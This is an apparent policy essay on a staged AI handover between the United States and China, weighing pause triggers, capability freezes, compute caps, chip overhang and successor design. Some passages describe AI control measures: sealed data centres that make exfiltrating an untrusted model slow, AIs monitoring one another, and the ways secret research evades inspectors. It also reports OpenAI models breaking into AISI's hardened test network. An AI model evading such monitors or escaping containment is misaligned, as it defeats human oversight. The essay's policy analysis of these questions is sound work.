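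Finke nevertheless recommends a date as a stopgap. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out what evidence should allow AI development to resume. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. At a four-month doubling time, five years would bring 15 doublings, or about 33,000-fold growth, though a cap on compute should slow that considerably. A country could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so the signatories would have time to stay ahead of an outsider that had just acquired the chips.

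Dates can also space out steps. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a minimum interval between frontier releases by the same company, which the participants could shorten again if an outsider defected. Unlike a complete halt, this keeps companies ready to respond. But the paper's example counts only public deployments, so a company could keep improving unreleased models. A handover between rival governments would have to cover those too.

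A capability threshold adapts to the speed of progress. *Coordinated Pausing* describes an early version for companies. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and notifies the others, which pause related work as well. They resume only once they have adequate safety precautions. Some companies have adopted similar rules for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that the coding company Magic has promised to halt development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities. The review criticises a related promise to pause because it does not clearly define the threshold or explain what would count as sufficient mitigation. Rival governments would have reason to argue over both the threshold and the mitigation required.

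If progress is accelerating, each equal step in capability takes less time than the last, so the parties have less and less time to prepare for the next one. *AI breakout time* says that going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capabilities will be faster than going from 60% to 80%.

Evidence of safety is what the parties really want, but it's the hardest of the three to define. Finke rates progress in preparedness highest for accuracy but only medium for verifiability. A council of experts might disagree with governments about which risks matter, and companies would work to meet the literal terms of any test rather than its purpose. A long period without accidents is also weak evidence, since restricted systems may be safe for reasons that don't apply to stronger ones. Someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could also deliberately cause an incident.

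Tests can also be misleading. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models how a decision-maker should use such imperfect tests when nobody knows how dangerous a finished AI system is. Its initial chance of causing a catastrophe may be anything from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced the risk by another 20%, so the tests follow safety progress instead of the calendar. The system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so it passes 90% of the time if the risk is 10% and 80% of the time if the risk is 20%. Even five passes in a row, with the risk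 unchanged, would make the odds of a 10% risk rather than a 20% risk only 1.8 times as high. Such tests can therefore identify a very dangerous system, but they can't show that a system is safe.

Tests are still useful. Bostrom finds that the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing them and to wait if it keeps failing, which a fixed date doesn't allow. This helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on a failure, and two governments under pressure to finish a handover might not be.

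Evidence-based rules also have a minimum duration. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that makes two promises: the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling, and AI development will never run more than 12 months late. In the main scenario, without any safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, even if development had stopped. Reducing the danger that much takes 5.8 halvings, each of which takes 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety research, so the research takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for development at full speed plus the 12 months of delay.

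If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the research alone would take more than 30 months, and the regulator could not keep its promises on both the completion date and the level of safety. Nobody has measured this productivity, so parties who promise each other both might find that they cannot deliver them.

The following table applies each rule to three rates of progress, again with an allowance of two doublings, or fourfold growth.

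| What ends the stage | Slow: doubling every 24 months | Fast: doubling every 4 months | Accelerating: first doubling in 4 months, each later one 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date, after 12 months | 1.4-fold growth; the parties may wait needlessly | 8-fold growth, twice the allowance | 10-fold growth in the first stage, about 40-fold in the second |
| Fourfold growth in capability | Lasts 4 years, or forever if progress stops | Lasts 8 months | Too short for the checks from month 26 |
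| Evidence of safety | May end early, or never if the tests are too strict | No limit on growth while the parties wait | The evidence is out of date when it arrives |
| Whichever comes last | Lasts at least 4 years | At least 8-fold growth | About 10-fold growth or more, then about 40-fold or more |

A "whichever comes last" rule, under which the parties cannot move on until every condition is met, is less cautious than it sounds because it sets only a minimum length for a stage. While the parties wait for the slowest condition, capabilities keep growing and the response window may keep shrinking. Requiring capability growth before the handover can proceed also makes little sense. With slow progress, that requirement would hold up a safe successor for years, and it would reward a party for pushing its AI forward.

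A better rule would let the next stage begin only after a minimum period had ended and a test had been passed. If AI capability reached an agreed limit before then, its growth would halt until the parties were ready to move on. This rule is inferred from how the simpler ones fail, and no government has tried it. It also requires a way to halt growth that both sides can verify.

### Where the slow stages belong

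If only a few stages can be slow, Bostrom's work suggests putting them after the successor exists but before it has much authority. Until the successor exists, safety researchers have to work with weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it is available, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, moderate for several years and then very slow for a long time.

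The best pause in this model is often between a few months and a few years long. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a handover, the parties would build the successor quickly, then test it and give it its first tasks slowly. The three months of testing and twelve months of transfers estimated earlier would roughly cover the two most productive phases.

Much of the criticism concerns the "swift" half of that advice. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and assumes that superintelligence could greatly extend their lives. On that basis, even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth taking. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader asked why the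 interests of existing people should be so central, and the person who replied conceded that this was not necessarily the right standard.

People who give more weight to future generations would accept longer delays. But regardless of whose interests count, the case for pausing late depends on whether safety research goes faster once the finished system is available, which Bostrom assumes but does not measure.

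Gan tests the assumption by comparing a 12-month pause at different points in an 18-month takeoff. The value of a short pause, measured in risk avoided per month, is

*mA* − *w*

Here *m* is the safety knowledge gained per month, *A* is all the danger still ahead and *w* is the danger per month of keeping the current AI (not the response window). Early in takeoff, AI is weak enough that waiting adds almost no danger, and new knowledge reduces the risk of everything that follows. At the usual level of safety research, the value of another month of waiting is highest at the start and becomes negative at month 15.9, when the existing AI is so dangerous that waiting adds more risk than it removes.

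In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later pause does better. A later start helps substantially only if safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of what researchers learn early stops being useful. In that case, the best time to start is month 9.2, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for starting at once. The 75% figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and the rest of the scenario also depends heavily on assumptions.

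A step can come late in the handover and still come early in takeoff, so these results conflict less than they seem to. The parties could study a finished successor while AI everywhere was still fairly weak, which would give them Bostrom's windfall without the danger that makes late pauses so harmful in Gan's analysis. To do this, they would have to start the handover before takeoff or hold capabilities down while they build the successor. If they began building once takeoff was under way, training and testing, at three months or more each, would take up at least a third of an 18-month takeoff, not counting construction.

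Another difficulty is that testing and transfers come late in the handover, when the response window is shortest if chips have been piling up. Bostrom advises making these stages the longest, but the risk of a secret advance is a reason to make them the shortest. The parties could reconcile the two by placing new chips under joint control, as described earlier, and inspecting frequently during each long stage.

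Bostrom also warns that a pause that comes too early can look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. This gives negotiators a reason not to use up political support on long delays in the design and construction stages, before either side has given anything up. They will need that support if the successor fails a test and both governments have to keep their national systems and honor their promises for several more months.

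## Must capabilities be frozen during the transition?

Capabilities probably don't have to be frozen for the whole transition. The national systems could keep improving slowly while the parties negotiate and build, but they could barely improve from the start of the successor's training until the last of them shuts down. On the shortest schedule estimated earlier, those final stages take about 21 months. If the parties can tolerate two doublings of capability in that time, the doubling time must be at least ten and a half months, compared with four months for coding now. A speed limit could achieve this in principle, but most proposed rules weaken as chips and methods improve.

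Nobody has designed a capability freeze for a handover. Existing proposals aim to slow AI for other reasons, mainly to give safety research time to catch up, and no government has fully implemented any of them.

### What each rule would hold still

| Rule | What it stops or slows | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Full freeze | All training of stronger models | The number of chips, research methods, and people's skill in using existing models |
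| Ceiling | Growth past an agreed level | Everything under that level, so a party that is behind can catch up |
| Speed limit | The rate of growth | Capability itself |
| Freeze on national systems only | Each party's own AI | The successor |
| Limits on AI that does AI research | The feedback from better AI to faster research | Research by people and by older AI |

Under a full freeze, as the AI Futures Project describes it, companies would have to use all their compute for *inference* (running finished models) for outside customers, and leave any other chips idle. Engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies could stockpile training data to use after the freeze. The project sees such a freeze as a stopgap. It thinks the United States could impose one on its own companies with almost no preparation, but two unprepared rivals might each have to switch off most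 of their AI chips for a while.

A ceiling on AI capabilities depends on a test that measures them. Current time-horizon tests can be wrong by several doublings, so the parties would have to set the ceiling well below the level they feared.

The fourth rule is specific to a handover, and no published proposal contains it. Suppose negotiators fix the successor's capability in month 6 of the shortest schedule, to match the national systems of that date, and engineers finish training it in month 17. With a four-month doubling time, the national systems would by then be almost seven times as capable on the chosen measure, and by month 35 about 150 times. Freezing the national systems gives the engineers a fixed target and leaves the successor, which both governments can inspect, as the only AI still growing in capability.

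### Plan A: a rising ceiling, then a pause

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The most complete short summary is by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who wrote some of the plan's text and supports it.

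The two countries make their deal in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides audit. In the early 2030s they let AI advance again, under a ceiling that both raise at the same time and by the same amount. The existing companies still train the models, and anyone in the world can use them. In 2035 the countries stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and go no further until 2040.

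They spend those five years using the expert-level AIs, mainly to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably want what their makers intend. Because the plan doesn't assume that these AIs are trustworthy, they run in sealed data centres with so little outgoing bandwidth that smuggling a model out over the network would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything they do. By 2040 people trust the AIs enough to give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while elected and party leaders still make policy. Each country or company decides what its own AIs should value, so there is no single successor, and the AIs bargain with one another over conflicts.

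Alexander's main objection to stopping AI progress permanently is that treaties break. The START agreements on nuclear arms lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Training also gets cheaper, and once a university-sized cluster can produce a dangerous AI, inspectors could not find every cluster. Both points matter less for a three-year handover, which needs a treaty that lasts longer than the Iran deal but not nearly as long as START.

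Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects the objections. The most basic is that superintelligence is a long way off, so slowing down has drawbacks and no benefit. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he did not know where to begin. Someone who agrees with Lee should also reject a freeze in a handover, but national systems could still outgrow the successor. The researcher Richard Ngo complained that readers can't easily tell the plan's goals from its forecasts. By contrast, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the plan would still achieve much of its purpose if governments carried out only its core, verification and openness about research.

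### MIRI's compute cap, and how a cap erodes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, would halt AI progress much sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop progress before AI can automate AI research, and not resume it until the danger has passed, which could take decades. People could keep using existing models.

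The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Outside monitored facilities, nobody may keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The upper limit is low. By MIRI's figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and neither was the strongest model of its time. If the parties to a handover adopted this limit, they would have to exempt the successor, or it could hardly match the systems it was replacing.

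A fixed cap on compute is not a freeze, because methods improve. What matters for capability is *effective compute*, the number of operations multiplied by how much each one achieves. If a cap allows *C* operations and methods improve by a factor *r* each year, effective compute after *t* years is

*C* × *r*ᵗ

With threefold yearly improvement, the same cap allows 3 times the effective compute after one year, 9 times after two and 27 times after three.

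The threefold yearly gain from better methods is an assumption, since recent measurements of progress in methods alone are scarce. It fits an older estimate by the think tank CNAS that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. That estimate includes cheaper hardware, which doesn't loosen a cap on operations. Methods may now be improving faster. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as before. That finding covers more than methods, but if progress in methods alone had doubled in pace, the gain would be ninefold a year and 729-fold over three years.

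To hold effective compute constant at the threefold annual rate, the coalition would have to lower its 10²⁴ FLOP limit to about 3.7 × 10²² within three years. Small clusters would also become a problem. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40% of peak would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. After three years of threefold annual improvement, they could get the same result in under ten weeks. The run would still need approval because it would exceed 10²² FLOP, but the cluster could legally be outside any monitored facility, so inspectors might never learn of it.

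MIRI proposes restricting research as well as compute. Its agreement would outlaw research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. The coalition could also change the thresholds. MIRI concedes that all this would give up useful AI and the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors, and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. It also says the political will does not exist yet.

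### Slowing the research instead

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, by IFP's count, asked the US government to develop ways to pace automated AI research. The AI Futures Project responded within about a week with *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggested three rules besides the full freeze.

One proposal would fix how companies divide their compute. At least 70% would go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. The code and results of the safety research would be open to everyone. Inspectors would then not need to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used this compute to make its models stronger would be giving the results to its competitors.

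Gan's model of takeoff normally assigns half of all compute to capability research, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a cut to 5% reduces the speed to about 32%. By the model's equations, an 18-month takeoff would then last about 33 months, rather than three times as long, because the company's 5% share keeps growing along with its total stock of chips. After about 20 months, that 5% would support as much research as half the stock did at the start. A percentage limit therefore weakens over time, much as a fixed cap does, and regulators would have to keep tightening it.

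Another rule would let companies use an AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a much shorter wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but calls for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Anthropic itself has begun with a 14-day wait, which could grow longer, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

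The table shows the minimum gap there would be between the research AI and the frontier under each waiting period. The figures are simple arithmetic, and the one-month doubling time is hypothetical.

| Waiting period | Frontier's lead, 4-month doubling | Frontier's lead, 1-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 60 days | 1.4-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 90 days | 1.7-fold | 7.8-fold |
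| 9 months | 4.8-fold | 512-fold |

Unlike the compute rules, a waiting period gets stricter as progress speeds up. A 14-day wait changes almost nothing at the current pace, so people who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development can easily accept it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered a case in which six more generations of Claude lie between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and six of 90 days to about 18 months. The 18 months is an upper limit on the delay, because the older models can continue the research during each wait.

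Readers of the AI Futures Project's proposal said the nine-month rule had two practical problems: capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on how well aligned the new models were, and it is hard to define when training ends. Another reader estimated that any such American rule would take four to six years to come into force, including legislation, rule-making and lawsuits. Someone replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days, both after the September 2001 attacks and during the pandemic.

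Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted the time for security and alignment work and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei also wants the law to block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

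The AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would cap it at, for example, about 1% a month on average. The project admits that this is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One advantage of a risk ceiling is that a company can meet it by withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer design, as well as by slowing down. But the ceiling depends entirely on the assessors' judgment. Companies would pressure the assessors, a government could use them against a firm it disliked, and Washington and Beijing would struggle to agree on whom to appoint.

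### When only one side slows down

The best rule for one country can be wrong for the world if a rival keeps racing. Gan compared the AI Futures Project's rules in a model where a follower six months behind continues at full speed. The risk ceiling and the lag on research models both reduced the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raised the global chance of one.

This is because both rules slow the leader most in the second half of the capability scale. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger lies there, and a leader at full speed crosses it in the last three months of takeoff. The slowdown is why the rules protect this stretch so well, but it also lets the follower catch up at high capability, with only half as much safety knowledge gained per month. The world then has two very dangerous programmes at once. The rules on dividing compute avoid this by spreading the delay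 over the whole of takeoff.

The AI Futures Project ranks the rules the other way round. It wants most of the delay to come late, when the risk is greatest and capable AIs can help with safety research, so it considers a constant compute share inferior. The two rankings conflict less than they appear to, because Gan's reversal depends on an unrestrained rival and the project recommends moving from domestic to international rules as early as possible. Gan's inputs are also assumptions, many taken from the project.

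In the same model, a racing follower never overtakes a leader that uses at least 0.86% of its compute for capability research. A leader that uses 0.5% for capability research and a quarter for safety loses the lead after about 20 months. The AI Futures Project's figure of 5% is well above the 0.86% threshold.

A handover binds both sides, so they could use rules that act late without this penalty as long as both obeyed them. The penalty would return if either side cheated or a third country stayed out of the deal. MIRI thinks a deal between only the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

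### The overhang

The most serious technical objection to a freeze is the *overhang*, the unused chips and methods that can pile up during the freeze and allow a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. If compute doubles every six months, there will be 64 times as much after a 36-month freeze. If researchers also triple the efficiency of their methods each year without applying them, effective compute could jump 1,728-fold.

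Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies the objection to the AI Futures Project's plan. Under Plan A, compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 might therefore take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. The danger could also break the deal, because a government that feared a sprint by its rival would be tempted to sprint first.

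By the same estimate, a 64-fold overhang would make takeoff 18 times as fast, shortening it from 18 months to one. Gan's equations give about three and a half months. Both are shorter than the time the parties would need to test the successor again.

The AI Futures Project replies with the threat described earlier, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction, to destroy the compute built since the deal. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its new ones in Canada, where the other side's forces could easily reach them. One critic in Mowshowitz's collection could not imagine Canadian voters agreeing to this.

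Forethought has more doubts about whether the threat is credible than about the engineering. If China caught the United States cheating and carried out the threat, it would lose its own data centres too, and probably its chip factories and robots, since otherwise both sides could quickly rebuild. Fear of retaliation restrains each side under nuclear deterrence, but here it would discourage the innocent party from punishing the cheat. Forethought suggests letting a highly reliable AI decide whether to carry out the threat, which a government might find harder to accept than the original problem.

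Its other suggestion is to stop building chips and let AI improve slowly through better methods. That removes most of the overhang, and the parties could change their minds later, whereas a country that has built data centres will not want to demolish them. But methods leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do, and a large model that reasons in readable text is probably safer than a small, efficient one whose reasoning nobody can follow. Forethought leans towards starting with this approach but isn't sure.

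The choice is easier for a handover than for a ten-year plan, because the successor needs a known quantity of chips by a known date. The parties could agree to produce those and few others. If the treaty failed, they would still have to settle who got the shared data centres, but countries would not be holding a 64-fold surplus of chips.

### Who gains from standing still?

A freeze locks in countries' relative positions in AI, and the United States is currently ahead. By Forethought's figures, the United States holds 80% of the world's AI compute before the Plan A deal, China 8% and everyone else 12%. Freezing everything would preserve the ten-to-one ratio between the United States and China.

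American proposals do little to reassure Beijing on this point. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that capabilities must grow more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. It proposes coordinating with China on safety while keeping controls on chip exports. Anthropic has argued that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if America keeps its compute advantage. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. To China, this can look like an offer to slow down together while America keeps holding China back.

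Some Chinese observers have noticed the commercial interests too. In June 2026 Anthropic said it favoured a pause if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed days earlier for a stock market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion. This comment from one university centre does not show what the Chinese government would accept. In public, Xi has favoured coordination on AI risks but has not endorsed a freeze.

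Plan A expects China to welcome the deal, because a country that is losing a race should be glad of an enforced tie. The plan would give China a tie or something close to it. By 2040 the American share of compute falls to 35% and China's rises to 20%, and because all research is public, China catches up on methods as well. Forethought objects that if the deal then collapsed, China would be far better placed to win, and that a Chinese victory might mean a single global dictator. Both Plan A and Forethought are American-leaning, and neither bases its forecast of Chinese behaviour on evidence from Chinese officials.

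It is hard to persuade China to accept a freeze that preserves the American lead, or the United States to accept a ceiling that lets China catch up. A handover offers a way around this problem, since both governments will eventually give up their own systems and share the successor. But to accept being behind during the earlier stages, China would have to trust that the last stage will happen. The parties could make that easier by giving the side that is behind an equal say over the successor from the beginning.

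### Research that no inspector sees

Research ideas are harder to detect than chips, which are large and give off heat. Plan A would deal with hidden research by publishing everything. In one episode of the AI Futures Project's scenario, researchers get close to *continual learning*, a design that lets an AI learn on the job from small amounts of data. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice at once. The method would be worth a great deal of money, but it would also defeat pre-release safety tests, because a model could acquire new abilities after release. The public argues about whether to allow it, while any secret project can read the same papers.

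In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wanted security clearances for AI researchers, criminal penalties for spreading advances, and Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant objected that if officials from both countries watched all the research, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret. The participant argued that the agreement would then survive only if each government was too afraid to try.

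The same applies to a joint successor, whose methods both governments will know. One defence is to choose methods that help only at very large scale. A participant in the discussion said, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Forethought proposes designing chips and software for each other so that the best software runs badly on other chips. Unlike companies in a race, the parties to a handover can write such a requirement into the agreed design.

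### Safety research and the benefits of stronger AI

A freeze might stop the research that makes AI safe. Plan A goes up to expert-level AI before pausing so that billions of such AIs can work on alignment. MIRI would stop well short of that. Its president, Nate Soares, praised the plan but expects people who work with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be that nothing like present methods can produce a safe superintelligence, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades governments to shut everything down.

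Nobody can yet test who is right about superintelligence, but the question in a handover is only whether engineers can make one successor of known capability safe enough for the tasks it takes on. Once that successor exists, they can study it directly. They need it to stay the same while they do, and they need compute for experiments, much of which a freeze on training would free.

The lost benefits depend on how long the freeze lasts. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, a freeze of two or three years could lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. Alexander adds that the risks from other dangers AI might help with, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, keep accumulating during a delay, though he thinks they justify a limit measured in decades. Existing models would stay in use during the freeze, and much of the benefit of current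 AI comes from people learning to use it. Under the AI Futures Project's rule on dividing compute, frontier AI companies would have to use most of their own compute to serve customers.

In Gan's simulations, the first year of a pause brings most of the reduction in risk. A joint pause of 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, while lengthening a pause from 36 months to 48 lowers it only from 2.3% to 1.5%. These figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from the other.

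### A different rule for each stage

| Stage | National systems | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate and ratify | Waiting periods and limits on research compute, under domestic law | Does not exist |
| Inspect compute and build shared facilities | The same limits, with a freeze at each site once inspectors control it | Design work only |
| Train | Frozen | Grows to an agreed ceiling |
| Test | Frozen | Frozen, except for repairs that trigger a new test |
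| Transfer tasks | Frozen | Frozen within each batch of tasks |
| Retire national systems | Frozen until they shut down | Frozen |

A freeze during the negotiations would be only a promise, because no inspectors would be in place to confirm it. It would also be less necessary, because eight months of talks and ratification at a four-month doubling time bring two doublings, the most the parties were assumed to tolerate in one stage. The main danger at this point is acceleration. A waiting period for research AI guards against it better than the other rules do, provided it is much longer than 14 days, and governments could impose one on their own companies without a treaty. IFP has recommended that Washington use its existing dialogue with Beijing to draw up joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification, which would shorten the next stage.

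Inspection and construction take another six months, and by then uncontrolled growth would reach 11-fold, or three and a half doublings. Limits on research compute should be in force by this time. If they cut the pace to about a third, as the 5% share does in Gan's model, the doubling time would at first rise from four months to about a year.

The freeze on national systems should begin in month 14, when training starts, if the inspectors are ready. Gan's example allows cooperation for 18.9 months after a freeze begins, so this period would end in month 33, during the final stage. With an earlier freeze, it would end in the middle of the transfers. The 18.9 months apply only if the follower is still six months behind when the freeze starts.

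If AI progress slowed on its own to a doubling every year or so, the parties could rely on a ceiling instead of the freeze. If it sped up to a doubling every month or two, they would have to freeze much earlier, even if that meant switching off chips they could not yet monitor.

Frozen systems will still need maintenance, because attackers will find new flaws in them and a government can't leave an AI that runs its networks unpatched for 21 months. The treaty would have to permit security fixes, require each side to show them to the other before applying them, and require a test afterwards to confirm that the repaired system is no more capable than before.

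## What if the design goes out of date, or the successor outgrows it?

Negotiators can keep the successor from being out of date when it arrives by agreeing on its purpose and permissions early and waiting to set its capability until just before training starts. If it later proves stronger than they agreed, the safest first response is to reload the last version both parties approved, under a rule that requires no new vote. Nobody has tried either policy in a handover. The case for them rests on a calculation about space travel, recent tests of AI hacking, two treaties on other subjects and the economics of contracts.

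### When a slow ship should wait for a faster one

A starship that leaves today may arrive after a faster one that leaves decades later. Travellers therefore have a reason to wait, and may wait forever if ships keep improving. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an incentive trap and showed that, at a given rate of growth, one departure date brings the earliest arrival.

Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, sets out the formula. If the trip would take τ₀ years at today's speed, and speed doubles every *h* years, a traveller who waits *t* years arrives after

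*t* + τ₀ / 2^(*t*/*h*)

years in total. Each year of waiting adds a year to the first term and shortens the second, but by less each time. Heller's example is a trip that would take 100 years now, with speed doubling every 15 years.

| Years of waiting | Years of travel | Years until arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 50 | 65 |
| 33 | 22 | 55 |
| 45 | 12.5 | 57.5 |
| 60 | 6 | 66 |

The best date to leave is when waiting another year would save exactly a year of travel. The trip then takes *h*/ln 2, or about 21.6 years in this example. If the trip already takes less than that, waiting only delays the arrival.

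The website Centauri Dreams quotes Kennedy's example of a 12,000-year trip to Barnard's Star, with speed doubling every century. Travellers who waited about 690 years could make the trip in 100, and would arrive some 11,000 years before anyone who had left at once. A reader of the site objected that waiting can stop the progress people are waiting for. In 1982 the reader had spent a year running a computation on a $100,000 machine, and a $400 home computer could later do the same job in under two hours. But if everyone had held off buying, the reader argued, no sales would have paid for the better machines. Kennedy replied that the calculation works for any systematic growth, including accelerating growth, and that a group that left at the wrong time could arrive last.

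### When to fix the successor's capability

In a handover, the work that AI can shorten is the closest equivalent to travel time. The earlier example of a 36-month programme had 21.6 months of such work. If AI progress halves the time this work takes every 12 months, then by Heller's formula the parties should wait nearly four months before starting, and they would finish about two weeks sooner. Even that gain is doubtful, because engineers can switch to better AI tools halfway through a project, while a ship keeps the engine it left with. The parties may as well start without waiting.

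Choosing when to fix the successor's capability is harder, because national systems keep improving. Suppose the negotiators match the successor to the best national systems of the day. If those systems double in capability every *D* months, then *L* months later they are 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the design. This ratio depends only on *L* and *D*, so waiting a year to fix the design gains nothing if the engineers then take just as long to build it. The parties should instead shorten the time between fixing the capability level and finishing the system.

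As calculated earlier, the shortest schedule has national systems almost seven times as capable as the design by the end of training if the negotiators fix the design's capability level in month 6. This assumes that national systems double in capability every four months. If the negotiators fix the level in month 14, when training starts, national systems end up only 1.7 times as capable. Freezing national systems from month 14 would remove the gap for the later design, but they would still be four times as capable as the earlier one.

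Legislators might not like voting in month 8 on a treaty that leaves out the successor's capability level. The negotiators could fill the gap with a formula, such as "as capable as the strongest national system on the first day of training". But a party could then hide its best model to keep the successor weak, or rush out a stronger one to raise the level, and today's capability tests can be wrong by several doublings. A better compromise would be to ratify a floor and a ceiling, and choose the level between them when training begins.

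Replaceable parts would give the parties some protection if the choice turns out badly. The treaty could treat the chips, the monitoring equipment, the list of permitted tasks and the model as separate components, so that the parties could swap the model and keep the rest. The model's abilities are harder to separate because one set of weights holds them all. Engineers cannot reliably remove its hacking skill without affecting its planning. A new model would need about three months of training and three of testing. If national systems were still doubling every four months, they would have grown 2.8-fold by the time it was approved.

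The parties could also promise to share their own advances with the joint project. A government whose engineers found a better training method would have to hand it over, perhaps within 30 days. This would keep the successor current, but the promise is hard to check because a valuable method may be a few lines of code. A party that planned to cheat would share its second-best ideas and keep the best. Keeping the promise would also teach a party's methods to its rival, which could then catch up faster if the agreement failed.

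Of these options, fixing the level late depends least on the parties being honest, and it has little downside if the legislators accept a range. Replaceable parts are worth having in any case. A duty to contribute is best limited to methods that the engineers need for the successor, which both sides will learn anyway.

### How far one model generation can jump

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy had no weak path planted by its designers for models to find, and it followed many of the best practices in cyber defence. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures for three OpenAI models.

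| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Broke in on all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Broke in on all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Suppose a treaty had barred the successor from being able to take over a hardened company network, with Zero Energy as the test. A successor like Sol would have complied fully. One built a generation later would have broken the limit on every run, and inspectors would have seen no intermediate score to warn them. AISI spent five months designing and building the test network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to hold for much longer.

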